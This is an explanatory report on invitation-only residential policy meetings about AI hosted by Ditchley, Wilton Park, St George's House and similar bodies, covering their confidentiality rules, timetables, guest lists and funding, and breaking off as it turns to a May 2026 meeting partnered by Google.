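# Private residential policy meetings on AI: Ditchley, Wilton Park and similar hosts

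## What these meetings are and who hosts them

From 2 to 4 December 2024, leaders from government, business and civil society met at Wiston House, a sixteenth-century manor in West Sussex, to discuss how African states could use artificial intelligence. The host was Wilton Park, an agency of the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) that mainly runs such discussions. The FCDO and Google were partners, the usual term for departments, companies and charities that pay for a meeting or help to organise it. Wilton Park's public account of the meeting is *Successfully Harnessing AI in Africa* (2025). Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* summarises the meeting's non-binding recommendations, which included an African-led framework for responsible AI, training for African governments and stronger data governance.

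The Africa meeting was a residential convening, which is an invitation-only policy discussion where participants stay, eat and talk at one secluded venue, usually for one to three days. The host chooses the guests and does not sell tickets. People in this field use "convening power" to mean a host's ability to bring together people who would not otherwise meet, such as a civil servant, a company's head of policy and a critic of both. Because the guests share a house, their conversations continue over dinner and at breakfast. Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) lists "renowned British hospitality" alongside diplomatic expertise and discretion as the things that set the agency apart. The groups are fairly small. Wilton Park's 65 policy meetings that year drew an average of 50 people each.

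The meetings also have confidentiality rules. Most hosts use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The Ditchley Foundation in Oxfordshire has its own rule. Finally, the meetings have no power to decide anything. Timothy Persons, who wrote up a May 2026 meeting at Wilton Park as its rapporteur, ended the account with the agency's standard disclaimer that any recommendations are "for participants and are not a statement of policy" for Wilton Park, the FCDO or the British government (Persons 2026, *Conclusion*).

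### Summits, committees, conferences and track two

At an intergovernmental summit, delegations speak for their states and negotiate a text that their governments are then responsible for. Not every event called a summit is intergovernmental. In April 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament about a forthcoming "summit" on childhood and AI, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The event was a residential meeting at Wilton Park, which called it a policy dialogue. The guests came from technology companies, charities, regulators and the British government, along with a group of young advocates, and no states negotiated with each other.

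Britain hosted the first of the government summits on AI, the "AI Safety Summit", at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government billed it as the world's first summit on AI safety, covering misuse and loss of control (*PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there. South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, followed by France's "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 and India's "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. Over the series, the agenda widened towards economic growth and access to the technology. Private hosts often present their own meetings as groundwork for such formal gatherings. After Wilton Park fed ideas into a British development conference in May 2026, its chief executive, Tom Cargill,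 wrote of its "preparatory, supporting and 'next steps' role" in *Trust, Technology and Global Partnerships*, though he was not writing about the AI summits.

Unlike a government advisory committee, a residential meeting has guests rather than members and no duty to advise anyone. Ministers appoint a committee's members, give it terms of reference and expect advice from it, often over several years. A public conference admits anyone who registers, and its speakers know that journalists may quote them by name.

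Some events are hard to place in one of these forms. In January 2025 the think tank Chatham House, where the confidentiality rule originated, and the UK branch of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association ran a three-day workshop on AI and security for 30 parliamentarians from 15 legislatures. Its length and group size fit a residential meeting, but it is better classed as a workshop for legislators. It took place at the British parliament, where participants do not stay overnight, and Chatham House (2025) published the names of British politicians who took part, including Feryal Clark and Chi Onwurah, in a news release.

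Track two dialogue overlaps with residential convening. Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one". Track two means talks on international problems between people who do not represent governments, such as retired officials, scholars, business people and scientists. If serving officials join in a personal capacity, the talks are usually called track 1.5. These terms describe who is talking and about what, while "residential convening" describes the setting and the rules, so one meeting can be both. Wilton Park applies the track two label to its UK–Korea High Level Forum, which brought together senior figures from business, parliament, the media and universities in the two countries. The AI meeting that fits the label best is the International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, which brought together Western and Chinese scientists. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*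 (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, dates it to 18–20 October 2023. Most of the other AI meetings at these houses mix serving officials with the companies they may one day regulate, and often discuss what one government should do at home, so they are not track two in the strict sense.

### The hosts

The Ditchley Foundation is a private charity. Sir David Wills, a philanthropist, founded it in 1958 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe. According to Ditchley Foundation's *Our History*, he was motivated by memories of the Second World War and the dangers of the Cold War. He had bought an estate without intending to live in its mansion and wanted to keep the house and farmland together, so he gave the house and its park to the new foundation for conferences. The foundation reports that his own money supported it through its uncertain early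 years. Affiliates in the United States (from 1964) and Canada (from 1981) recruit participants and pay for their travel, and a German board began work in 2023. Trustees, who are also company directors, oversee the charity, and a programme committee advises on subjects, according to Ditchley Foundation's *Our Governance*. According to the American Ditchley Foundation, Ditchley holds ten to twelve conferences a year, and its purpose has grown from Anglo-American understanding to dialogue among nations generally.

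In the year to March 2022, Ditchley took in £1.3 million, about £1.04 million of it from donations and legacies, and spent £3.1 million, according to its official register entry, the Charity Commission's *The Ditchley Foundation*. Two years later its annual income was £76.7 million. Open Charities' *The Ditchley Foundation*, a compilation of charity data, lists assets of £102 million by March 2025, which may include property, and yearly spending of £4.6 million. With reserves on that scale, Ditchley can choose an unwelcome subject without first asking a government department for money.

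Wilton Park, by contrast, is part of the UK government. It began in 1946 on a Buckinghamshire estate, where German prisoners of war and British speakers discussed democracy, and it kept the estate's name when it moved to Sussex. FCO's *Wilton Park Framework Document 2019* (2019) gives the founding purpose as helping to restore peace and democracy in Europe. Wilton Park has been an executive agency, meaning a unit of a department with its own chief executive and accounts, since 1991, according to the UK government's *Wilton Park 2023 Public Body Review* (2024). It has no legal personality separate from the FCDO, according to FCDO's *Wilton Park Executive Agency framework document 2025* (2025). The Foreign Secretary appoints the chair, approves the strategy and the annual plan, and answers to Parliament for the agency. Its managers must propose events that align closely with the government's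 foreign policy.

Wilton Park nevertheless describes itself as "operating within government while maintaining independence". That can be true of how it runs a discussion and whom it lets speak, but it is hard to see how it could be true of the programme as a whole. The FCDO lines in its 2025/26 accounts add up to about £5.6 million, or 62 per cent of its £9.0 million income. Part of this was a new fund through which the department's directorates and embassies can apply for meetings on the Foreign Secretary's priorities. The fund supported 27 of the year's 65 policy meetings. Wilton Park also works more directly inside government. With the defence think tank RUSI, it ran workshops on Britain's future AI strategy for senior officials from across Whitehall. RUSI's *UK Government's Future UK AI Strategy* records that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation,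 a government advisory unit, supported the workshops. Wilton Park's future at Wiston House is also uncertain, because the lease on the privately owned house runs out in March 2027.

St George's House is in Windsor Castle and belongs to the College of St George, a fourteenth-century religious foundation. According to Future Agenda's *St George's House*, the Duke of Edinburgh and Robin Woods, then Dean of Windsor, founded it in 1966 as a place where people of influence could discuss contemporary issues. St George's House Trust's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists it as a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee. The house calls its meetings "consultations". It held one on threats and opportunities from AI on 19 and 20 October 2023, overlapping with the scientists' dialogue at Ditchley and less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Participants split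 into four working groups, on misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and lawmaking. The organisers deliberately left "existential risk" off the agenda, and St George's House's *AI* (2023) warns strongly against planning only for long-term risks. Participants at Ditchley were preparing for a summit about losing control of AI, while those at Windsor were hearing that elections and deepfakes should come first. Much of that difference came from the choice of host and guests.

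The closest American counterpart with a public record on AI is the Ashby Workshops, run by the non-profit Fathom. The 2026 edition brought together policymakers, technologists, business leaders, faith communities, labour advocates and national security experts for three days under the Chatham House Rule. Fathom appears to use exercises more than the British houses do. Participants played the two sides in a simulated negotiation on AI between the United States and China, and found that they had to agree on a policy at home before they could bargain abroad. In another session they designed an independent body to rate AI products for children. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says in *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI laboratories, whereas Wilton Park has Google as a repeat partner.

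### The record on AI at Ditchley and Wilton Park

Ditchley took up AI early, with a conference in December 2017 chaired by the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt. The guests included entrepreneurs, politicians, journalists and a pastor who worked on AI and theology. Ditchley Foundation's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists "we don't know yet" among the most frequent conclusions. The group thought general artificial intelligence was a long way off and regulation premature, but it wanted more research on safety, which it expected the market to neglect. By January 2024 the tone had changed, and Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2024) opens by reporting a clear sense among participants that AI was an unprecedented technology. Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) reports that participants at a conference a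 year later agreed almost unanimously that AI would be transformative and was moving faster than they had expected. That group consisted of security and technology leaders, mostly American and European, rather than the broader mix of 2017, so it is impossible to tell from the notes how far anyone changed their mind.

Wilton Park discussed AI as part of meetings on other subjects before it held many meetings on AI itself. In October 2023, participants in a three-day dialogue on future war considered whether AI might shift the military balance by 2035 (Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024)). Since 2024 the agency's AI meetings have mostly concerned aid, defence, public services and children. No publicly recorded title is about the safety of the most capable models. Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026)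 cover the two 2026 meetings. Ditchley's most recent meeting was unusual because King Charles III convened it, it took place in Scotland, and the confidential talks that followed, which Ditchley facilitated, led to a set of published principles (Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026)).

The two hosts have run at least twelve meetings since 2017 at which AI was a main subject. A dash means that the partner, if there was one, is uncertain.

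| Date | Host | Title or subject | Partner | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 Dec 2017 | Ditchley Foundation | Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | – | Summary note |
| 18–20 Oct 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | International Dialogue on AI Safety | University of California, Berkeley | Signed statement |
| 25–26 Jan 2024 | Ditchley Foundation | Transforming democracy | – | Summary note |
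| May 2024 | Wilton Park | Risks and opportunities of AI on humanitarian action | – | Annual report entry |
| July 2024 | Wilton Park | Strategic implications of AI in the military domain | – | Annual report entry |
| 2–4 Dec 2024 | Wilton Park | Successfully harnessing AI in Africa | FCDO; Google | Report |
| 27 Feb–1 Mar 2025 | Ditchley Foundation | AI and national security in 2025 | – | Summary note |
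| March 2025 | Wilton Park | AI and knowledge management in evaluation synthesis | – | Annual report entry |
| June 2025 | Wilton Park | AI against technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction | Global Partnership against the spread of such weapons | Annual report entry |
| 20–22 Apr 2026 | Wilton Park | Childhood in the age of AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; children's charity NSPCC | Report, July 2026 |
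| 11–13 May 2026 | Wilton Park | Harnessing and adopting AI in emerging economies | FCDO; Google | Rapporteur's report, September 2026 |
| Sept 2026 | Ditchley Foundation, at Dumfries House | Principles for AI | King Charles III, as convenor | Principles, December 2026 |

Where the table gives only an annual report entry, Wilton Park may also have issued a separate report. Its schedule lists the June 2025 meeting under June 2026, a misprint that affects every event from April to December of that financial year.

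This list may be incomplete because Wilton Park does not publish even the titles of what it calls closed or offline events, those where the guests, partners or themes require extra sensitivity. It counted 65 policy meetings for 2025/26 but listed 59, and any of the other six could have been about AI.

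## How a meeting is run and what its confidentiality rule allows

Wilton Park keeps the titles of some meetings private, but Ditchley published the full timetable for "Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025", a meeting held from Thursday 27 February to Saturday 1 March 2025. The timetable and accompanying discussion paper show how a host organises two days of private talk.

### The terms of reference

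Ditchley calls its discussion paper "terms of reference", although it does not assign anyone a task. The paper put roughly sixty questions to guests over about five pages. Some were narrow, such as how NATO could coordinate its members' purchases of AI. Others were broad enough for a separate conference, such as whether AI needs an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections, or whether the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, should become a project under national or international control. Covering every question would have left about nine minutes for each, so the paper was more a list of topics to choose from than an agenda.

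In the paper, Ditchley also described the subject as a problem for democracies facing adversaries, and it gave some answers before the discussion began. For instance, it said that computing reserves and shared resources would make democracies less dependent on hostile states. It did ask about treaties and back channels, but a guest who thought the race between states was itself the main danger would have had to argue against Ditchley's framing.

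At a Ditchley meeting in November 2024, a group of British and American officials and investors suggested "TRAIN", a transatlantic network that would combine access to AI chips with shared data sets. Ditchley presented the idea to its February guests as one way to widen access to computing power among allies.

### The timetable

Guests arrived for lunch on Thursday. According to the Ditchley Foundation's programme, the first session was a briefing at two o'clock on what AI could do and what was coming next. Two plenaries (sessions for the whole group) followed at four and six, one on threats and opportunities for national security and the other on building resilient AI capabilities. In each 90-minute session, the director introduced the speakers, who made opening remarks, and then anyone else who wanted to talk raised a nameplate. The day ended with drinks and a dinner with assigned seats.

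On Friday morning the guests split into three working groups. Group A discussed AI capabilities and the infrastructure behind them, Group B discussed defence, deterrence, arms control and ethics, and Group C discussed the resilience and cohesion of society. Each group met for ninety minutes, took an hour's break for coffee or a walk in the grounds, and then met for another hour. After lunch everyone returned to the library, where the chair and rapporteur of each group had about half an hour to present the main points "as they see them" and hear additions from the group's other members.

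The conference rapporteur then spoke about the two days as a whole, including any recommendations and the questions on which people disagreed. This last session took forty minutes, including brief final comments from the floor and the director's closing remarks. The timetable had no slot for drafting a text or voting. The meeting's "conclusions" therefore depended a good deal on what a few rapporteurs had noticed and thought worth repeating.

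The conference closed at five. At half past five, Ditchley held a one-hour Zoom briefing where invited members of its wider network heard the main findings and asked questions. A black-tie dinner followed, though the Ditchley Foundation tells guests that a business suit is acceptable. Guests left on Saturday morning after breakfast.

Wilton Park runs its sessions in much the same way. Its *Event format* describes a rectangular table for 38 to 40 people, with more chairs around the edge of the room. The agency asks speakers to be brief and provocative and not to repeat official policy, and it discourages slides. Its guide for partners sets a usual limit of four ninety-minute sessions a day, each with two or three speakers who talk for no more than ten minutes. A Wilton Park programme director normally chairs the sessions.

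### How much each person can say

The formal sessions at Ditchley lasted nine hours and 25 minutes in total, excluding the Zoom briefing, with four and a half hours on Thursday and four hours and 55 minutes on Friday. In a 2022 call with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, Ditchley staff said its conferences usually have 30 to 40 people (transcript on SayIt, 2022). If 40 people shared the formal time equally, each would have about 14 minutes.

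That figure is a little too low, because the three working groups met at the same time, so three people could speak at once. An equal share of the speaking time was about ten minutes in the plenaries and eleven or twelve in a group of 13, or roughly 22 minutes over two days. Opening speakers and rapporteurs used a good part of this time, so an ordinary guest had less. Wilton Park's guests have even less. When 50 people share a session's hour of open discussion, each has 72 seconds.

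The meals, drinks and breaks took longer than the sessions, adding up to about 12 hours and 50 minutes between lunch on Thursday and the first vehicle leaving after dinner on Friday. People could also hold many conversations at once. In groups of four, an equal share of that time would be more than three hours per person. Even if people spent only a third of it on AI policy, each could say far more than in the library.

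This balance fits what Ditchley's staff told Tang about their purpose. They said that Ditchley was not a think tank, did not really produce reports and had its effect "through people", who took what they learned back to their own work. They also said it had begun holding discussions for eight to ten people almost every day of the week, alongside its two- and three-day conferences.

### What participants may repeat

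Under the Ditchley Rule, as published by the Ditchley Foundation, participants may reuse the content of a discussion but may never reveal who said what. The rule also covers conversations outside the formal sessions, such as those at breakfast. Guests take part in a personal capacity and do not speak for a country or institution. Ditchley does not record the discussions, and it promises to follow the rule in its own reports.

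The rule also describes contributions as made "in strict confidence". This must cover only who said what, because participants may reuse the substance and Ditchley itself briefs outsiders over Zoom.

The Chatham House Rule dates from 1927 and is now used far beyond the institute. According to a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On the Chatham House Rule*, AI safety workshops run by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, and by a research centre at Berkeley have used it. The Rule's full wording covers the speaker's affiliation as well as identity, and the phrase "nor that of any other participant" makes attendance secret too. Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a conference handout reprinting the institute's guidance, confirms that the list of participants should stay among those taking part. Ditchley, by contrast, includes a list of participants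 in each of its conference reports, according to Ditchley Foundation's *Past Events*.

Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines "off the record" information as information that nobody may use for publication, and the institute keeps this category for cases where its Rule is not strict enough. Wilton Park also calls its sessions "off the record" but means something weaker. Its protocol bars people from quoting or identifying a participant without that person's express permission. A speaker may choose to go on the record, and journalists may ask other guests for interviews. Wilton Park also sends everyone a report of the conclusions without names, and the report appears on a public website.

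| | Ditchley Rule | Chatham House Rule | Wilton Park protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing what people said | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned, but the host issues an unattributed report |
| Naming the speaker | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only with the speaker's permission |
| Naming who attended | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Only with the person's permission |
| Talk outside the sessions | Covered | Depends on how much of the event the host puts under the rule | Not mentioned, except for social media |

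Chatham House can expel a member who breaks its Rule and can refuse to have a non-member back, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at other hosts' events. The published Ditchley Rule includes no penalty, though the obvious one would be for Ditchley to stop inviting the offender.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an official hears a good argument at Ditchley for testing AI models before release, and puts it in a brief to a minister the following week. The Ditchley Rule and the Chatham House Rule both allow this. Wilton Park's protocol does not forbid it, and even a strict "off the record" rule bars only publication, not internal briefs. But if the minister asks whose argument it is, the official cannot answer "an American AI company" under the Chatham House Rule, because that reveals an affiliation. The Ditchley Rule also bars that answer if only one such company was in the room. The minister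 therefore gets the argument without knowing who stands to gain from it. A careful official could ask the company to make the point again in an ordinary meeting, where a civil servant can record who said it.

In a second case, an employee of an AI laboratory learns over dinner that a rival has an unreleased capability. The rules give the rival almost no protection, because they keep the speaker's identity secret but not the information. The employee is free to tell colleagues that somebody in the industry has solved the problem, which may be all they need to know. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) treat this as a serious risk in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people organising talks between American and Chinese experts. They argue that leaked insights could speed up the most advanced work, spread know-how to reckless developers and make laboratories unwilling to send staff. They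 suggest setting separate guidelines against sharing technical details and inviting guests who are likely to follow them.

Some hosts have added such a clause. The AI Security Forum asks participants to "exercise discretion in sharing sensitive details", in addition to any rule that applies to a session. The published Ditchley Rule has no equivalent, so it relies mainly on speakers to judge what is safe to share. Competition law may also apply. Chatham House notes that its Rule is not meant to conflict with that law, and companies that share commercial plans at a meeting cannot assume that a non-attribution rule makes it legal.

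Naming who attended is a breach under the Chatham House Rule but not, on its wording, under Ditchley's. The best-documented test came in February 2023, when Ditchley hosted politicians from both main British parties for a private discussion of how to make Brexit work better. The story reached the press within days. The Irish Times' *Secret British cross-party summit held to confront failings of Brexit* (2023), first published by the Guardian, named more than ten of the guests and quoted the meeting's papers. If Ditchley's usual rule applied, neither the list of names nor a source's account of the "main thrust" of the discussion, which identified no speaker, broke it. But a source also told the reporters that Michael Gove, then a cabinet minister, had been very "honest" about the shortcomings of Brexit. That was a plain breach if the source was a participant.

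The names alone caused trouble. Peter Foster, a journalist who had been a guest, insists in The New European's *Die-hards with a vengeance* that the meeting was "private, but not secret", but the Daily Mail wrote of a secret plan to unravel Brexit, and the politician Nigel Farage warned of a sell-out. Downing Street said that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had not known about the meeting in advance, according to the Jersey Evening Post. An official or company employee whose presence at an AI meeting would be awkward runs the same risk of being named at Ditchley.

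People break the stricter rule without noticing. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, admits in *On the Chatham House Rule* to several breaches, including forwarding his wife a logistics email that showed every participant's address. Many people he asked at such events did not know that the rule covered attendance. He would keep attendance secret only for people who ask, and expects few to do so.

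A remark can identify its speaker even when no name is given. Under Chatham House's guidance, participants should do nothing to identify a speaker "either explicitly or implicitly". The Ditchley Rule does not mention hints, but a description that lets a listener work out who spoke surely discloses the speaker's identity. This can easily happen by accident. Garrabrant once told an acquaintance that "someone" had given an interesting talk on a certain topic, and the acquaintance, who had seen the talk elsewhere, knew at once who it was. The risk is greater in AI because so few companies train the largest models. A comment on what it is like to run such a training project could point to one or two people on a published guest list. Publishing the list therefore weakens Ditchley's promise to protect speakers' identities, unless people who repeat a remark leave out the identifying detail that made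 it interesting.

### The hosts' argument for seclusion

In their own descriptions, taken together, the hosts argue that people hold back when they may be quoted, that time together in a secluded place builds trust, and that people who trust one another share information or make concessions they otherwise would not.

People probably hold back when someone may quote them. According to Chatham House's guidance, the Rule lets people voice views that may differ from their employers' without worrying about their reputations. *Chatham House Rule*, from the American research institute RFF, similarly credits the Rule with helping groups get more candid information. These hosts are describing their own methods, but the reaction to the Brexit meeting supports their claims. A minister suffered politically for attending a discussion of a policy's faults, and others will have noticed.

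The AI meetings provide weaker evidence that confidentiality encourages frankness. According to the Ditchley Foundation's summary of the February 2025 conference, participants complained of a gap between what governments said about AI and what they did. The complaint is fairly blunt for a group of national security and technology leaders, but many people make it publicly under their own names.

One objection to the rule is that it does not protect speakers from others in the room. A civil servant may worry less about newspapers than about the senior colleague across the table, and a start-up's founder may worry most about the investor at dinner. Another is that people who cannot be quoted can exaggerate or lobby with little risk. Guest and colleagues favour confidentiality for talks among scientists, but they concede that it may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways" and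 might do more harm than good at meetings between governments. They give the counterexample of Asilomar in California, where biologists met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering and the organisers invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this made the recommendations more legitimate because nobody could dismiss them as the work of a secretive group of scientists.

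The claim that seclusion builds trust rests mostly on experience from other fields. Guest and colleagues draw on the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and on handbooks by people who run track two talks. Shared meals and outings seem to have helped participants form relationships at both the conferences and the talks. Tang appeared to accept this when Ditchley invited her to a conference in Britain. She could not spare the time, so she asked to send a colleague in London whom she already trusted, remarking that social bonds, unlike white papers, were hard to pass on second-hand.

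The host also has to be trustworthy. The FCO's *Tailored Review of Wilton Park* concluded that the agency's distance from its parent department let it hold discreet conferences that people respected for their neutrality. But the department was reviewing its own agency, so this conclusion is not strong evidence of what a foreign critic or a rival government would think.

The published records of the AI meetings do not show whether trust grew. Ditchley set aside almost thirteen hours for meals and breaks, which shows how much the hosts value informal talk. Testing whether it builds trust would mean surveying guests before and after, or counting how many were still in touch a year later, and neither host has published such data for these meetings. Some guests may already have trusted each other, since many of the mostly Western group in February 2025 probably knew each other or each other's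 employers. For strangers, two days may be too short. Guest and colleagues point out that strong relationships tend to come from meeting the same people repeatedly, while a host that keeps changing its guests gets many weaker ones. Friendliness also has a drawback, since officials may find it harder to regulate a company firmly after two pleasant evenings with its head of policy.

The claim that trust leads people to share information or give ground is the most important for policy, but it has the least support. Track two talks do offer examples of how it can happen. Guest and colleagues describe a deadlock in which each side thought its own politics was messy and the other side's was orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. The facilitator, Peter Jones, broke the deadlock by pointing out that they could not both be right. It is hard to imagine either side admitting to disorder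 at home in front of the press.

The AI meetings' records contain nothing so specific, though they do show Ditchley carrying its own ideas from one meeting to the next. TRAIN went from the investors' meeting in November 2024 to the February 2025 paper, and Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026) presents a conference planned for 26 to 28 February 2026 as building on the 2025 one. Neither example shows that a company disclosed something it would otherwise have kept back, or that an official gave up a position. The scientists at Ditchley in October 2023 did agree on a signed statement, but its text cannot show whether they would have agreed just as easily by email.

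Participants speak only for themselves, so even a sincere concession may have little effect outside the meeting. A laboratory's policy chief who accepts the case for outside testing does not commit the laboratory to it. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand how little influence some of them have within their own organisations. Otherwise, they warn, people may feel betrayed when another participant's employer does the opposite of what that participant had seemed to support.

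## Who is invited, who pays and whether that is fair

Nobody joins these conversations without an invitation, and the host's convening power and its partners largely determine who gets one.

### How a guest list comes together

Prominent guests tend to attract other prominent guests. A minister is more likely to give up two days if the head of a large company is coming, and the company is more likely to send its head if a minister will be there. So it makes sense for a host to secure a few prominent guests early and build the rest of the list around them, which favours people whose names or job titles others recognise. In its framework document for Wilton Park, the FCDO wants the agency to have a reputation for bringing "the right individuals together". In the same document, it tells Wilton Park to support Britain's international priorities, so the right individuals are at least partly those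 who are useful to the Foreign Secretary.

Ditchley finds new contacts through research and recommendations, and often introduces them to its style of discussion in a small group first, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024*. People usually recommend people they know, so this method probably keeps drawing on the same circle unless the research finds people outside it. That circle includes politicians and technology companies. Douglas Alexander, a Labour politician and former cabinet minister, chaired the committee that advises Ditchley on subjects. By April 2025 he was a trade minister, and the Ditchley Foundation listed him among its governors with Julie Brill of Microsoft and Vint Cerf of Google. Governors elect the trustees and advise on the foundation's direction. That role is well short of choosing guests, but it means the governors'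 employers already have ties to Ditchley.

A partner can influence the guest list more directly, because it may propose the subject, the speakers, the background reading and some of the guests. Wilton Park describes its partners as the organisations that "commissioned" its work, and stresses that it designs meetings jointly with them. Partners do not always pay. The agency's schedule for 2025/26 lists 84 besides the FCDO and marks 32 of them as "intellectual" partners that gave no money. One of the 32 was the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which helped with the June 2025 meeting on AI. A company's logo on a Wilton Park report therefore shows that it had a part in the meeting, but not that it paid.

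### Counting the guests

St George's House published a list of the 35 people at its October 2023 consultation on AI, with a job and employer beside almost every name. Sorted by the employer on the list, they were:

| Sector | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | Microsoft; the AI firm Faculty; the consultancy Arthur D. Little |
| Universities | 8 | Cambridge; King's College London; University College Cork |
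| Central and local government | 5 | Ministry of Defence; 10 Downing Street; two councils |
| Public-sector membership and advisory bodies | 4 | Local Government Association; Socitm, a network for council technology staff |
| Charities and other non-profits | 3 | Cumberland Lodge; Convergent Research |
| Social enterprise | 1 | AIConfident |
| Rapporteur | 1 | A freelance writer |

Leaving out the rapporteur, companies had 38 per cent of the places and central government had 9 per cent. But few of these companies were the kind that the Bletchley summit focused on. Microsoft was the only technology giant, and nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The others included start-ups, investors, a law firm and a leadership consultancy that sent two people. No trade union or consumer group was on the list.

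Some guests had connections that their job titles don't show. Maury Shenk attended as the founder of the education company LearnerShape. According to the biographies that St George's House also published, he was a director of PeopleCert as well and had run the London office of the law firm Steptoe & Johnson. PeopleCert's chief executive and a Steptoe partner were both at the meeting. Neil Lawrence counts as a university guest, but he held Cambridge's DeepMind chair and had spent three years at Amazon. Four of the nine people from government and public-sector bodies had a post or honorary membership at Socitm. None of this is improper, and a small host has to start with the people it knows. But these connections mean that the 34 guests brought fewer independent points of view than the table suggests.

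The list also lets outsiders ask about possible conflicts of interest, because it gives participants' names and employers. Wasim Khaled ran Blackbird.AI, which sells tools for detecting manipulated information, and one of the four working groups was on misinformation. He may have been there because he understood the problem, because he had something to sell, or both.

Ditchley says its conference reports come with lists of participants, which would allow the same count for its AI meetings. Wilton Park's published accounts of its two AI meetings in 2026 describe the guests only by type, but it did publish a sector breakdown of the 3,239 people at its policy meetings in 2025/26. Foreign ministries supplied 25 per cent, universities and research institutes 16 per cent, and businesses 10 per cent. International organisations and ministries other than foreign and defence supplied 9 per cent each,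 and non-governmental organisations 8 per cent. The sector was left blank for 14 per cent. Businesses had a much smaller share than at St George's House, but the figures cover meetings on subjects from nuclear weapons to children's care, and the mix at a meeting on AI may have been quite different.

### Who pays

The Ditchley Foundation gives guests free rooms and meals in exchange for their time and expertise. This removes one barrier to attending, but guests still have to spend two or three days away from their usual work. That absence matters little to a company with a large policy department but is a serious loss for a charity with only one policy officer.

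Ditchley can afford the hospitality largely because of the Wills family. Its income jumped to £76.7 million in 2023/24 because Catherine Wills left it a legacy of about £75 million, including land, houses, investments and some racehorses. In the same year Ditchley raised £1.047 million in donations and drew £1.7 million from its existing investments, against spending of about £4.4 million before the costs of the legacy. The Ditchley Foundation named its donors but, with one exception, did not say how much they gave. They included Microsoft, General Motors, Deutsche Bank, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley, which was also a partner in the scientists' dialogue of October 2023. The exception was Deutsche Bank, which covered the £142,000 that Ditchley spent on its new German branch.

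Government gives Ditchley little or nothing directly. The last government grant in the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE DITCHLEY FOUNDATION*, which covers the five years to March 2025, was about £60,000 in the year to March 2021. Gifts other than legacies came to about £0.73 million in the year to March 2025, or 16 per cent of spending. The legacy has not made Ditchley wholly independent of donors. It hopes to build investments of £70 million and draw no more than 3 per cent a year, or £2.1 million, which is less than half of what it now spends. Its trustees want partners' donations to pay for a larger programme. Its appeal seeks corporations, foundations and philanthropists who "share our ethos and mission", while its annual report says donors must respect its "resolute independence".

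Lumina, an American foundation concerned with education after school, has several ties to Ditchley. It gave Ditchley money in 2023/24, and its chief executive, Jamie Merisotis, was a Ditchley trustee and a personal donor. A three-day meeting on AI and higher education at Ditchley Park in November 2026 carried both organisations' names. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit* (2026) sets the question of how colleges might need to adapt so that students can benefit from AI. Lumina is a natural partner for that subject, but an academic who thinks colleges should keep AI out of most teaching would need somebody at Ditchley or Lumina to want to hear that view.

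Most of Wilton Park's money is public. In 2025/26 the FCDO provided 62 per cent of the agency's £9.0 million income, and non-government sources provided 24 per cent, or about £2.2 million. The remaining 14 per cent or so presumably came from other British departments and foreign governments. The accounts do not separate companies from charities, and the schedule of partners does not link partners to meetings or amounts. The closest available figure to a price is the average revenue per policy meeting, £121,000, which includes British aid money.

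Companies can also pay for a continuing connection with Wilton Park through its Global Impact Group, which businesses with a British presence and revenues of at least £12 million may apply to join. In return for an annual contribution, Wilton Park offers members "collaborative input into international policy dialogues" and contact with "key stakeholders". It caps the number of members and aims for variety when selecting them. Wilton Park's *The Global Impact Group* says members can also set their own agenda and put recommendations to government policymakers. The 32 members in 2025/26 included Meta, BAE Systems, the technology trade association techUK and two universities. Together they paid £195,000, an average of about £6,100 each, though some may have joined partway through the year.

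These sums are small, but Wilton Park wants more. It aimed to get 35 per cent of its revenue from non-government sources by 2025/26, fell short, and blamed the FCDO's new fund for meetings. Its next strategy calls for more money from the private sector and foundations and for a larger Global Impact Group. Wilton Park therefore has to keep potential sponsors happy, even if none of them asks for a favour.

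### Google and the May 2026 meeting

The meeting that is hardest for the hosts to defend is Wilton Park's of 11 to 13 May 2026, on how governments in emerging economies could adopt AI. Google and the FCDO were the partners. The guests included leaders from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Some came from governments that may soon choose suppliers of cloud computing and AI, and Google sells both.

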